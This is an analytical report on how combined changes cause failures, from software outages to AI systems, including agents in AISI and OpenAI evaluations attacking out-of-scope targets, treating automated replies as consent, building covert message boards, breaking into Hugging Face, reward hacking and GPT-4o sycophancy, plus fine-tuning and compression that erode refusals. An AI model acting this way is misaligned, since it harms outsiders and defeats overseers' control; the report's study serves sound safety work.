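The scheme opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because its counter was gone. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. If Knight had deleted Power Peg, left the counter alone, chosen a new flag or updated the eighth server, this would not have happened.

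Engineers then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers. Those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so they malfunctioned too. The old software had been safe only while the flag was unused. Like the workers at the acrylic acid plant in Himeji, the engineers restored one part of an old configuration when the rest had changed.

Several safeguards could have reduced the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not generally read such messages. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. In an earlier assessment, Knight had largely listed its controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12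 million to settle the case without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013).

#### Google Cloud

Google checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within its quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (Ventrata, 2025), a customer's reprint of Google's incident report, says that Google added new quota checks to the program that does this on 29 May 2025. Google released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when a policy used the new checks, and no such policy existed yet. The gradual release therefore did not test that part. Knight's staged installation probably had the same defect, since the scheme that used the flag had not yet opened.

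On 12 June someone added a policy with unintended blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking program crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within forty. But in the largest regions, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they relied on, which delayed recovery.

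Google concluded in its report that a feature flag, which lets engineers turn on new code for a few users at a time, would have exposed the problem in testing. I think that depends on timing. If Google had turned the feature on everywhere before the first policy arrived, the same policy could still have caused a worldwide crash. Sending out policy data gradually, with enough time to detect problems, is a better precaution, which Google also lists.

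The outage spread to companies and tools that relied on Google. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some of Cloudflare's services, including login checks, failed because they depended on Google Cloud. Google's status page was also down, so its first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

#### Cloudflare

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors. One Cloudflare product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. Every five minutes, a database query produces a file listing the request traits, called features, that the model should consider. The program that reads this file allowed up to 200 features, and the model used about 60.

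At 11:05 on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed database permissions to give users explicit access to tables they could already reach indirectly. The aim was tighter control, so that one user's bad query would be less likely to affect others (Cloudflare, 2025). The change also let users see the descriptions of those tables. A query used to build a configuration file did not specify which database it wanted, so it began returning entries from a second database as well. The extra entries pushed the file over its limit, and the program that loaded it crashed.

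Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which doesn't quite fit its other figures, since twice 60 is only 120, still below the limit. Either the file had more entries than the model used, or the second set of tables added more than a duplicate of each entry. Either way, a limit more than three times the number in use was not enough.

Cloudflare's permission change reached the database in stages, but each new file went to the whole network. For a while, some files were good and others bad, depending on which part of the database produced them, so the errors came and went. Staff suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to fail at the same time. They eventually stopped producing new files and reinstalled an old one. Unlike Knight's attempted rollback, this worked, because the old file was still compatible with the rest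 of the system.

The order of events partly determines which change counts as the trigger, as with the office assistant's three permissions. If Cloudflare had written the careless query a month after changing the permissions, the query would have been the trigger.

### What applies to AI systems

Much of an AI agent service is conventional software, so the same kinds of failure can occur in its harness, permission checks and configuration files. Cloudflare's bad file was an input to a model. An older version of the company's software kept running with the file but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots could have turned away many real people. An agent that receives a damaged instruction file might likewise keep working but behave worse.

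Engineers investigating an ordinary program can compare two versions line by line and see what changed. They can also compare two versions of a language model number by number, but they cannot work out from billions of small differences how its behaviour has changed. Engineers can usually reinstall the exact old version of a program, but an agent's owner may be unable to restore the old model if another company supplies it and has withdrawn that version. Even with the old model restored, the agent's memory may have changed, and the emails it has sent cannot be taken back.

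The NIST results apply best to an agent's settings. Ten on/off permissions give 1,024 configurations, but a test set described by LogiGear Magazine covers every combination of settings for any three permissions in 13 tests. One of those tests would give the office assistant access to private files, outside web pages and messaging all at once. A single run of that test might still miss a dangerous action, because a model's behaviour varies. If the action occurs in 1 per cent of runs, the tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

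The limit of six conditions is much less likely to hold for the text an agent reads. Researchers found the limit in programs whose inputs they could divide into a manageable number of values, and nobody can divide the possible contents of an email that way. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that testing combinations may be less effective when failures depend on the order of events, as they often do when an agent takes dozens of actions in a row.

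Outage records are also biased towards harm that people notice quickly. Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes because requests were failing worldwide. An agent that sends payroll figures to a stranger may answer every other request normally, so its owners may not find out for months, if ever. So Google's 70 per cent figure is a poor guide to the share of AI safety failures that follow a change.

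A remedy for outages can make an AI system more dangerous. After the June outage, Google planned to make its checking program "fail open", which means that if a check breaks, requests go through anyway. That is reasonable for a quota, where the usual result is some extra use. But if the check stops an agent from deleting a customer's records, failing open would remove that protection just when something had gone wrong. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends a safer response to invalid new data: keep running on the previous configuration until a person approves the new one.

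## Experiments on changed AI systems

Researchers can start an AI agent from the same state hundreds of times and alter one part of it, which they cannot do with a historical event such as the Battle of the Atlantic. If harmful behaviour becomes more common, they can attribute the increase to that change, provided that they altered only one thing and ran the agent enough times.

The number of runs matters because a language model's behaviour varies even when nothing has changed. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) took 152 cases in which a harmless-looking instruction had led an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 to do something harmful, and ran each instruction five more times. The agent did harm in 57.6 per cent of the new runs, and 19 of the instructions led to no harm in any of their five. Two runs of an instruction that leads to harm 57.6 per cent of the time will give different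 results nearly half the time, even if the agent is unchanged, so a tester who runs it once before a change and once after could easily report an effect that doesn't exist.

### Further training on harmless data

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the job they want it to do. Even harmless examples can weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) traces this finding to Qi and colleagues in 2023, and notes that He and colleagues showed a year later that the choice of harmless examples matters.

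*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested how little fine-tuning it takes to weaken a model's safety training. The researchers took safety-trained models that complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test and fine-tuned them on 100 ordinary examples from a public collection of instructions and answers. They also tested whether the damage comes only from examples that push the model's internal numbers in the opposite direction from its safety training, by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least. These did less damage than 100 random ones, but the models still complied with more than 52 per cent of the harmful requests.

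Models that process speech have the same weakness. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covered three models and four harmless datasets. Fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests from less than 10 per cent to as much as 87 per cent. The highest figure came from examples selected for their closeness to harmful material, so a company that picks its data for ordinary reasons may see a smaller effect.

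An owner who checks only whether a fine-tuned model has improved at its task would probably miss damage to its safety. *SPQR* (2025) found that when harmless fine-tuning caused image generators to produce harmful output again, their quality often stayed the same or improved. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) makes the same argument about compression.

Harmless training can also improve a model that is already damaged. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), narrow training had damaged a model so badly that it described an unrelated picture as a skydiving scene, an answer that an automatic judge gave a misalignment score of 95. After more training on the harmless part of a safety dataset, the model gave a judgemental, stereotyped answer that scored 55. This is one example, and the data differed from those in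 the other studies, but it suggests that the effect of harmless training depends on what earlier training did to the model.

These figures measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. They are not hazard rates, because a deployed system such as a payroll assistant may never receive such a request.

### Compression

Owners compress models to make them cheaper to run. The usual method, quantization, stores each of the model's internal numbers less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 16 bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values.

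*Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) compressed three models and tested them with questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Many of the questions don't contain enough information for an answer, so an unbiased model should choose "unknown". At 3 bits, the models chose "unknown" 17.4 per cent less often, and they showed bias on 6 to 21 per cent of the questions where they had previously shown none. The second figure probably overstates the damage, because random variation alone would make some of these questions worse and none of them could improve to offset that. But the effect grew as compression became more severe, which would be surprising if it were only noise.

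*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) uses a better control, which replaces the compression with other disturbances of the same size to the model. This lets researchers separate the harm specific to compression from the harm that any disturbance of that size would cause.

Other results are mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) calls the evidence on compressing a finished model inconclusive, and cites a 2024 study in which severe compression made models more vulnerable but moderate compression may have made them less vulnerable. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can make a model more likely to refuse. According to *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), earlier work found that pruning, which removes parts of a model, often does more damage than quantization. An owner therefore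 can't assume that a compressed model is as safe as the original, or that it is less safe.

### Instructions and permissions

Adding one sentence to an agent's instructions can change how often it attacks targets outside its scope several-fold. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on difficult cybersecurity exercises before its public release. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so the agent could not harm anyone. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, report that Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs, even though its instructions listed the networks it could attack. In some runs, for example, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. After the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope",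 Astra acted against outside targets in 4 of 49 runs.

That is roughly a sixfold reduction, with a plausible range of 2.4-fold to 17-fold if the runs were independent. The real uncertainty is greater, because all the runs used the same ten scenarios, which AISI had chosen for provoking this behaviour most often in early tests. The effect of the added line in more ordinary tasks is unknown.

The line narrowed the agent's stated permissions, but the simulated internet stayed open. Few experiments seem to change only what an agent can technically reach. This is a serious gap, since permissions are probably what owners change most often.

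In OpenAI's "auto-review" mode, a second model examines any action that needs elevated permissions before the agent carries it out. OpenAI tested this reviewer on recordings of a set of runs from its July 2026 evaluations, in which agents had broken into another company's systems, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. However, the recordings do not show what the agents would have tried after a refusal, a problem Zhao and colleagues also had with their safety gates.

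### Tools and memory

Installing a model in a harness usually adds several tools at once. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) put four models into five harnesses built for scientific work and compared each combination with the model alone. When users simply made a harmful request, some harnesses increased compliance, but another, STELLA, left it unchanged or slightly lower for all four models.

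The differences were much larger when an automated opponent kept rewording each request in response to refusals.

| Model | Compliance by itself | Compliance in the five harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 8–30% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6-Luna look equally safe when tested without a harness. In a harness, GPT-5.5 was less safe in its best case than GPT-6-Luna was in its worst. A company that tested only the bare models would have no reason to prefer either. The experiment doesn't show which part of a harness is responsible, because each harness has its own instructions and tools.

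Studies of single tools have mostly avoided the riskiest ones. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) gave seven small open models a tool that fetches one web page and tested them on 296 kinds of harmful request. It left messaging, payments and running code to future work, although messaging was the permission that completed the path to a leak in the office assistant example. Adding tools does not always increase harm. In the test of add-on skills by Wang and colleagues, the agent complied most often when it had none installed.

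Compressing a model's memory can also affect its refusals. Long conversations and documents cost money to process, so some systems compress them into a shorter internal form before the main model reads them. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests when the requests were compressed this way. The compressor had learned to preserve a text's meaning, but not the features that the main model uses to recognise a request it should refuse. Adding a matching signal to the compressed memory restored the refusals and kept the savings. An engineer might approve such a compressor to cut costs, thinking it has no effect on safety.

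### A new model in an old harness

AISI also ran its simulated exercises with earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code to an outside project, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in 29 per cent. AISI meant the exercises to provoke this behaviour and had turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, so the 29 per cent figure does not show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative, although GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues believe that Astra may sometimes have misbehaved because it noticed that the exercise was a simulation. If newer models are better at noticing this, the test itself could account for part of the difference between models.

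OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

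Both sets of results could be right. Most coding tasks have a legitimate solution, while AISI's exercises began after every legitimate attempt had failed. Astra may be safer than Sol when it can succeed legitimately and more dangerous when it cannot. Because the tests also counted different kinds of misbehaviour and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the outcome, this explanation should be tested by having both models attempt the same solvable and unsolvable tasks.

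An old setting can acquire a new effect without being edited, as happened with an automatic reply in AISI's harness. Whenever an agent asked the user a question, the harness replied, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement", which is a standard setting for tests that run without a person present. GPT-5.5 and Sol never asked for permission to attack an outside target, so the reply was harmless in that respect. In the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 per cent of runs, and in 44 per cent it treated the automatic reply as consent, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. Measuring how much the reply contributed would require replacing it with a refusal in half the runs.

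### Several agents in place of one

There is less evidence about the number of agents. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) organised groups of agents in three ways: with a visible leader, with a hidden agent directing the others, and with no leader. It tested each arrangement with two versions of the agents' safety instructions. The groups discussed an ethical dilemma or reviewed computer code over 15 turns. The study's main conclusion, given in its title, is that hidden direction makes agents less protective.

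All 365 runs used Claude Sonnet 4.5, because another model had failed at the tasks in a pilot. The researchers registered their plan after collecting the first half of the data, though they say they had not yet analysed any. Every condition used a group of agents, so the experiment can show whether the way agents are organised affects their behaviour, but not whether replacing one agent with several does.

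In OpenAI's July evaluations, agents working on separate tasks turned a file server into an unofficial message board. OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to use it. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. However, OpenAI did not assign difficulty at random, and hard tasks also keep agents working for longer. Measuring the effect of the contact itself would require a control group of agents with no access to one another.

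### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The September simulation followed a real incident at AISI. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, partly to compare a new practice network with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. All the runs had internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off.

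Only two models took such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to this behaviour and the runs were independent, the probability of a split at least this uneven in the same direction would be about 2 per cent. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

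The open internet and the missing classifiers may well have been necessary for the attacks, but they were not sufficient, since 112 runs had the same two settings and no such attack. Willison therefore went too far in thinking that those settings made the attacks "entirely unsurprising".

AISI says the difficulty of the task may also have contributed, as may a faulty prompt that in some runs led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. OpenAI says the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but AISI acknowledges that the prompt did not forbid deceiving people or using the open internet to solve the challenge. Some agents attacked outsiders even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the attacks.

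These runs don't show how much of the harm came from internet access or the classifiers, because neither setting ever varied. An agent with no route to the internet cannot write to a stranger, so internet access was necessary for any harm of that kind. But nobody knows how many of the 19 actions the classifiers would have blocked.

The shares of harm attributed to each setting need not add up to 100 per cent. If an attack needs both an open connection and a disabled classifier, closing the connection or turning the classifier back on would prevent it, so each setting accounts for all of the harm.

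In October AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests before resuming most of its work. If the next hundred runs pass without incident, AISI won't know which change was responsible, but that is a reasonable trade-off for an organisation whose first aim is to prevent another attack.

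### OpenAI's 100-fold reduction

After its own July incident, OpenAI created a test that measures how readily a model compromises computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) used in the production version of ChatGPT.

This is the largest effect of configuration in any of these experiments, but OpenAI gives little detail about it. In another passage of its report, OpenAI says that the tendency can fall to less than 1 per cent of the baseline, but there it specifies the harness and prompt of Codex, its coding agent, and calls the experiments preliminary. Neither passage gives the number of runs, and a reduction this large takes many runs to establish. If the original rate were 30 per cent, OpenAI would need about 1,000 runs without a compromise to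 be reasonably sure that the new rate was below 0.3 per cent. The word "can" suggests that the reduction may be smaller in some conditions.

OpenAI changed the harness and the system prompt together, so the result applies to the pair. Suppose, for illustration, that the original rate was 300 compromises per 1,000 runs. Then OpenAI has reported two of four possible measurements:

| Compromises per 1,000 runs | Research system prompt | Production system prompt |
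|---|---|---|
| Research harness | 300 | Not reported |
| Production harness | Not reported | 3 |

The 100-fold result is consistent with very different values in the two empty cells. The last column below gives the interaction factor from the arithmetic of combined changes. This factor is the rate with both changes times the rate with neither, divided by the product of the two single-change rates.

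| Possible explanation | Production harness only | Production prompt only | Interaction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change cuts the rate tenfold | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| The prompt does all the work | 300 | 3 | 1 |
| Either change is enough | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| Both changes are necessary | 300 | 300 | 0.01 |

The explanation matters when somebody edits the product. If a developer replaces the production prompt with a shorter one that has no safety effect, the rate becomes the figure under "Production harness only". It could stay at 3, rise to 30 or return to 300.

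An ablation, a test that removes one component at a time, can mislead a team when either of two components is enough to protect the system. Removing only the prompt has no effect because the harness still protects the system, and removing only the harness has no effect because the prompt still does. Two teams could each conclude that their component is useless and delete it, and the rate would rise 100-fold.

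### Experiments that vary several settings

A factorial experiment tests settings in all combinations. Few such experiments on AI agents measure harmful behaviour, and most of those vary only two or three factors. The study of scientific harnesses is among the most useful, because it crossed models with harnesses and found that the effect of one depended on the other. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) crossed two sets of instructions with two sets of test prompts and found an interaction in two of five models. The other three misbehaved too rarely to tell whether there was one. However, the user's request in that study changed along with the instructions.

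Other factorial work covers narrower questions. *Before Retrieval Begins* varied the components of 147 harmful requests, but not the configuration of the agent that received them. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* cites a factorial analysis of compression and sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. None of these experiments tests combinations of a new model, wider permissions and an extra tool, although all three might change in an ordinary agent service within a few months.

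One likely reason is the number of runs required. If each change in OpenAI's example cut the rate of compromises tenfold, estimating the interaction factor to within a factor of two would take about 3,200 runs for each of the four combinations, mainly because compromises are so rare in the safest one. The study of agent groups had 150 main runs of its ethical discussion across six conditions, or about 25 per condition if it divided them evenly. With 25 runs per combination and a yes-or-no outcome that occurs about half the time, researchers could reliably detect an interaction between two settings only if the effect of one differed by more than 50 percentage points depending on the other.

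## Incident reports from AI developers

AI companies routinely change several things at once, and they sometimes publish an account when the result goes badly wrong. In three such accounts, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, the developer blamed a combination of changes or conditions. These failures happened in working systems, which makes them more realistic than an experiment, but nobody held the other settings fixed while one changed.

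### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the more detailed of OpenAI's two accounts.

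To build an update of this kind, engineers make many small adjustments to the model's training, test each separately, then combine them into one model and test that. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score well. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

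OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the thumbs-up signal probably favored flattery. The evidence about memory is weaker, since OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

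Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 4 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 6 points with one change and by 2 with two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 2. As with the office assistant's three permissions, testing the changes singly or in pairs would miss the problem.

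But OpenAI did test the whole bundle before releasing it.

| Check on the combined model | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new model |
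| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but nobody flagged sycophancy |

So the reviewers assessed the dangerous combination without a test for sycophancy. The user trial was a poor substitute because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just rewarded the model for earning. A model trained this way should do well in such a trial whether or not its answers are good for people.

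OpenAI went with encouraging numbers over its testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision. The unease probably looks more significant in hindsight than it did at the time, because experienced testers may well also find something slightly off about models that turn out fine.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use, including user feedback, that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

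Restoring the old version removed every change at once. That is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but it doesn't show which changes mattered or whether they had to occur together. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, on 2 May, introduced a combination of changes as an explanation. The two accounts are compatible, since the combination included the thumbs-up signal, a form of short-term feedback, but neither includes a test that would decide between them. Testing every combination of the three named changes would require eight versions of the model.

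OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It later concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It added sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised that bad behaviour could block a release even when the metrics looked good, and planned an early trial for volunteers.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained in the spring of 2026 that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The changes lowered the quality of people's code and did not endanger anyone, but an engineer looking for a safety fault would face the same difficulties.

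On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had found slightly worse results at medium effort and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many disliked the results. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

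The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it cheaper and faster to resume an old session. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to discard the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it keep discarding reasoning on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' allowances faster than expected, which led to separate complaints. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

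On 16 April, alongside a new model called Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower reasoning default | Caching fault | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
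| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

At least one problem was present on 41 of these 47 days, but none affected everyone. The first did not affect users who had chosen high effort, and the second did not affect users who never left a session idle for an hour. Customers who called Anthropic's models directly, without Claude Code or its related products, had none of the three problems. To Anthropic, the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which was hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. When the company restored the reasoning default on 7 April, people who resumed old sessions still had a forgetful agent and could reasonably have reported that the fix had failed.

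A fault that affects only some sessions is also harder to detect in the overall figures. If one session in ten goes idle for an hour, and the bug doubles the failure rate of those sessions, failures across all sessions rise by only 10 per cent. By the approximation used earlier for incident counts, engineers would need about 1,650 failures from before the change and 1,800 from after it to detect that rise reliably. Engineers who already suspected that idle time mattered could look only at resumed sessions, where about 25 failures from before and 50 from after would be enough.

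The caching change had passed several human and automated reviews, tests of the component and of the whole program, and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce. One concerned message queuing and ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers were therefore looking in configurations where the fault seldom appeared, and they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. If someone had ended the display experiment during that week, the fault would have become more visible, and engineers might have blamed it on the end of the experiment.

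The length limits had passed several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, Anthropic ran more ablations on lines of the system prompt, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits.

This is the closest any of these accounts comes to a controlled test, but it doesn't establish everything Anthropic concluded. Anthropic says the limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes, and showing that would also require testing the limits without those changes. The drop was also small. If the evaluation measured the share of independent tasks the agent completed, and that share was normally about 70 per cent, reliably detecting a fall of three percentage points would take about 3,700 tasks with each prompt, or fewer if both prompts were tested on the same tasks. Chance is a less likely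 explanation because the drop appeared with two models, but Anthropic mentions only the evaluation that fell and doesn't say how many others it ran.

Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, test every prompt change separately on each model, and more gradually roll out changes that might reduce ability. The first measure fits the caching fault best, since internal and public versions had behaved differently. Anthropic also gave the faulty code to its automatic reviewer, which found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but missed it on Opus 4.6. One bug is not enough to estimate how many others Opus 4.7 would catch.

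The investigation began in early March, so the third change took place while it was under way. QCon San Francisco's *It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), a conference talk summary, describes this as a general problem with AI services, whose models, tools, permissions and prompts may already have changed by the time investigators act on what they have learned.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

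Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a model that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Its report also mentions further conditions. METR, which evaluates AI models, gives an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. The table draws on both accounts.

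| Condition | Standing or recent | What OpenAI did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could use an internal service that supplied software packages | Standing, by design | Blocked access on 20 July and later removed the service from this environment |
| Many test runs shared one login to that service | Standing, by design | Removed the login from new runs on 5–6 July |
| The safeguards used in OpenAI's products were off | Standing practice in tests of maximum ability | Kept the practice, but is strengthening isolation |
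| Some tasks were impossible | Standing, by mistake of the test's developers | Blocked the test on 20 July |
| A research model had been trained for persistence and teamwork | Recent, though in use by 26 June | Stopped all use of it on 25 July |
| Tens of thousands of agents started together, some with enough budget to run for days | Recent, from 7 July | Stopped the runs on 20 July |

Four of the six conditions were already in place, which makes this case quite different from the GPT-4o and Claude Code incidents. They resemble the latent conditions behind software outages, and the new model and the large July runs are the closest thing to a trigger. OpenAI writes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, but this is a general remark about live systems, not a finding about this incident.

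Training may also have contributed. OpenAI's later review found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. This is consistent with the model having learned the behaviour in training, but the trend alone can't show which part of the training was responsible.

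People at OpenAI had several chances to stop. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages through the package service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to similar activity in a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package service. Investigators then found that agents had taken control of it. The investigators took the service offline, rebuilt it and made repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were again exchanging messages and reaching the internet.

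"Unexpected" describes the events of May much better than those of July, because OpenAI already had evidence of unauthorised messages from two earlier months when testing resumed. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

The repairs of 5–6 July lowered the hazard by removing the shared login from new runs and closing a known weakness. A reviewer who compared 7 July with 4 July would therefore have seen a safer configuration. But the package service, the impossible tasks and the persistent model remained, the safeguards were still missing, and the new runs were very large. To see how much the whole configuration had changed, the reviewer would have had to compare it with an assessment that predated the research model.

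Information was also poorly shared. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says its existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 and 6 July. Knowledge of the 737 MAX's new software was similarly scattered among groups at the American aviation regulator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, fairly complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Readers learn what people decided on 27 June and 7 July, but not what they believed about the risk at the time.

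OpenAI's main procedural remedy is that staff are now expected to pause an activity if they receive a severe warning about it and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the warning is false. The company has also extended automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which may be true, but OpenAI designed that monitoring after it knew what the agents had done.

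#### The outside account

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR puts the total number of agents launched at "at least tens of thousands", so no more than about 6 per cent used the board. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't conclude from these shares that agents on the research model were more likely to join the attack, because they don't know how many agents OpenAI started on each model. If 95 per cent of all the agents launched ran on the research model, agents on the two models were equally likely to join.

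The two accounts differ on how many tasks were impossible. METR cites an estimate by the test's developers that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be exploited through the intended weakness. OpenAI reports that 22 per cent of the tasks had never been solved by any model. Both figures can be right if models sometimes solved tasks in ways the developers hadn't intended.

OpenAI and METR also differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as trying to find solutions online, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would examine how they had reached their answers. Hiding the solutions better would help if the agents were looking for answers, but would do less if they were stuck on an impossible task and trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. Removing the impossible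 tasks should help in either case.

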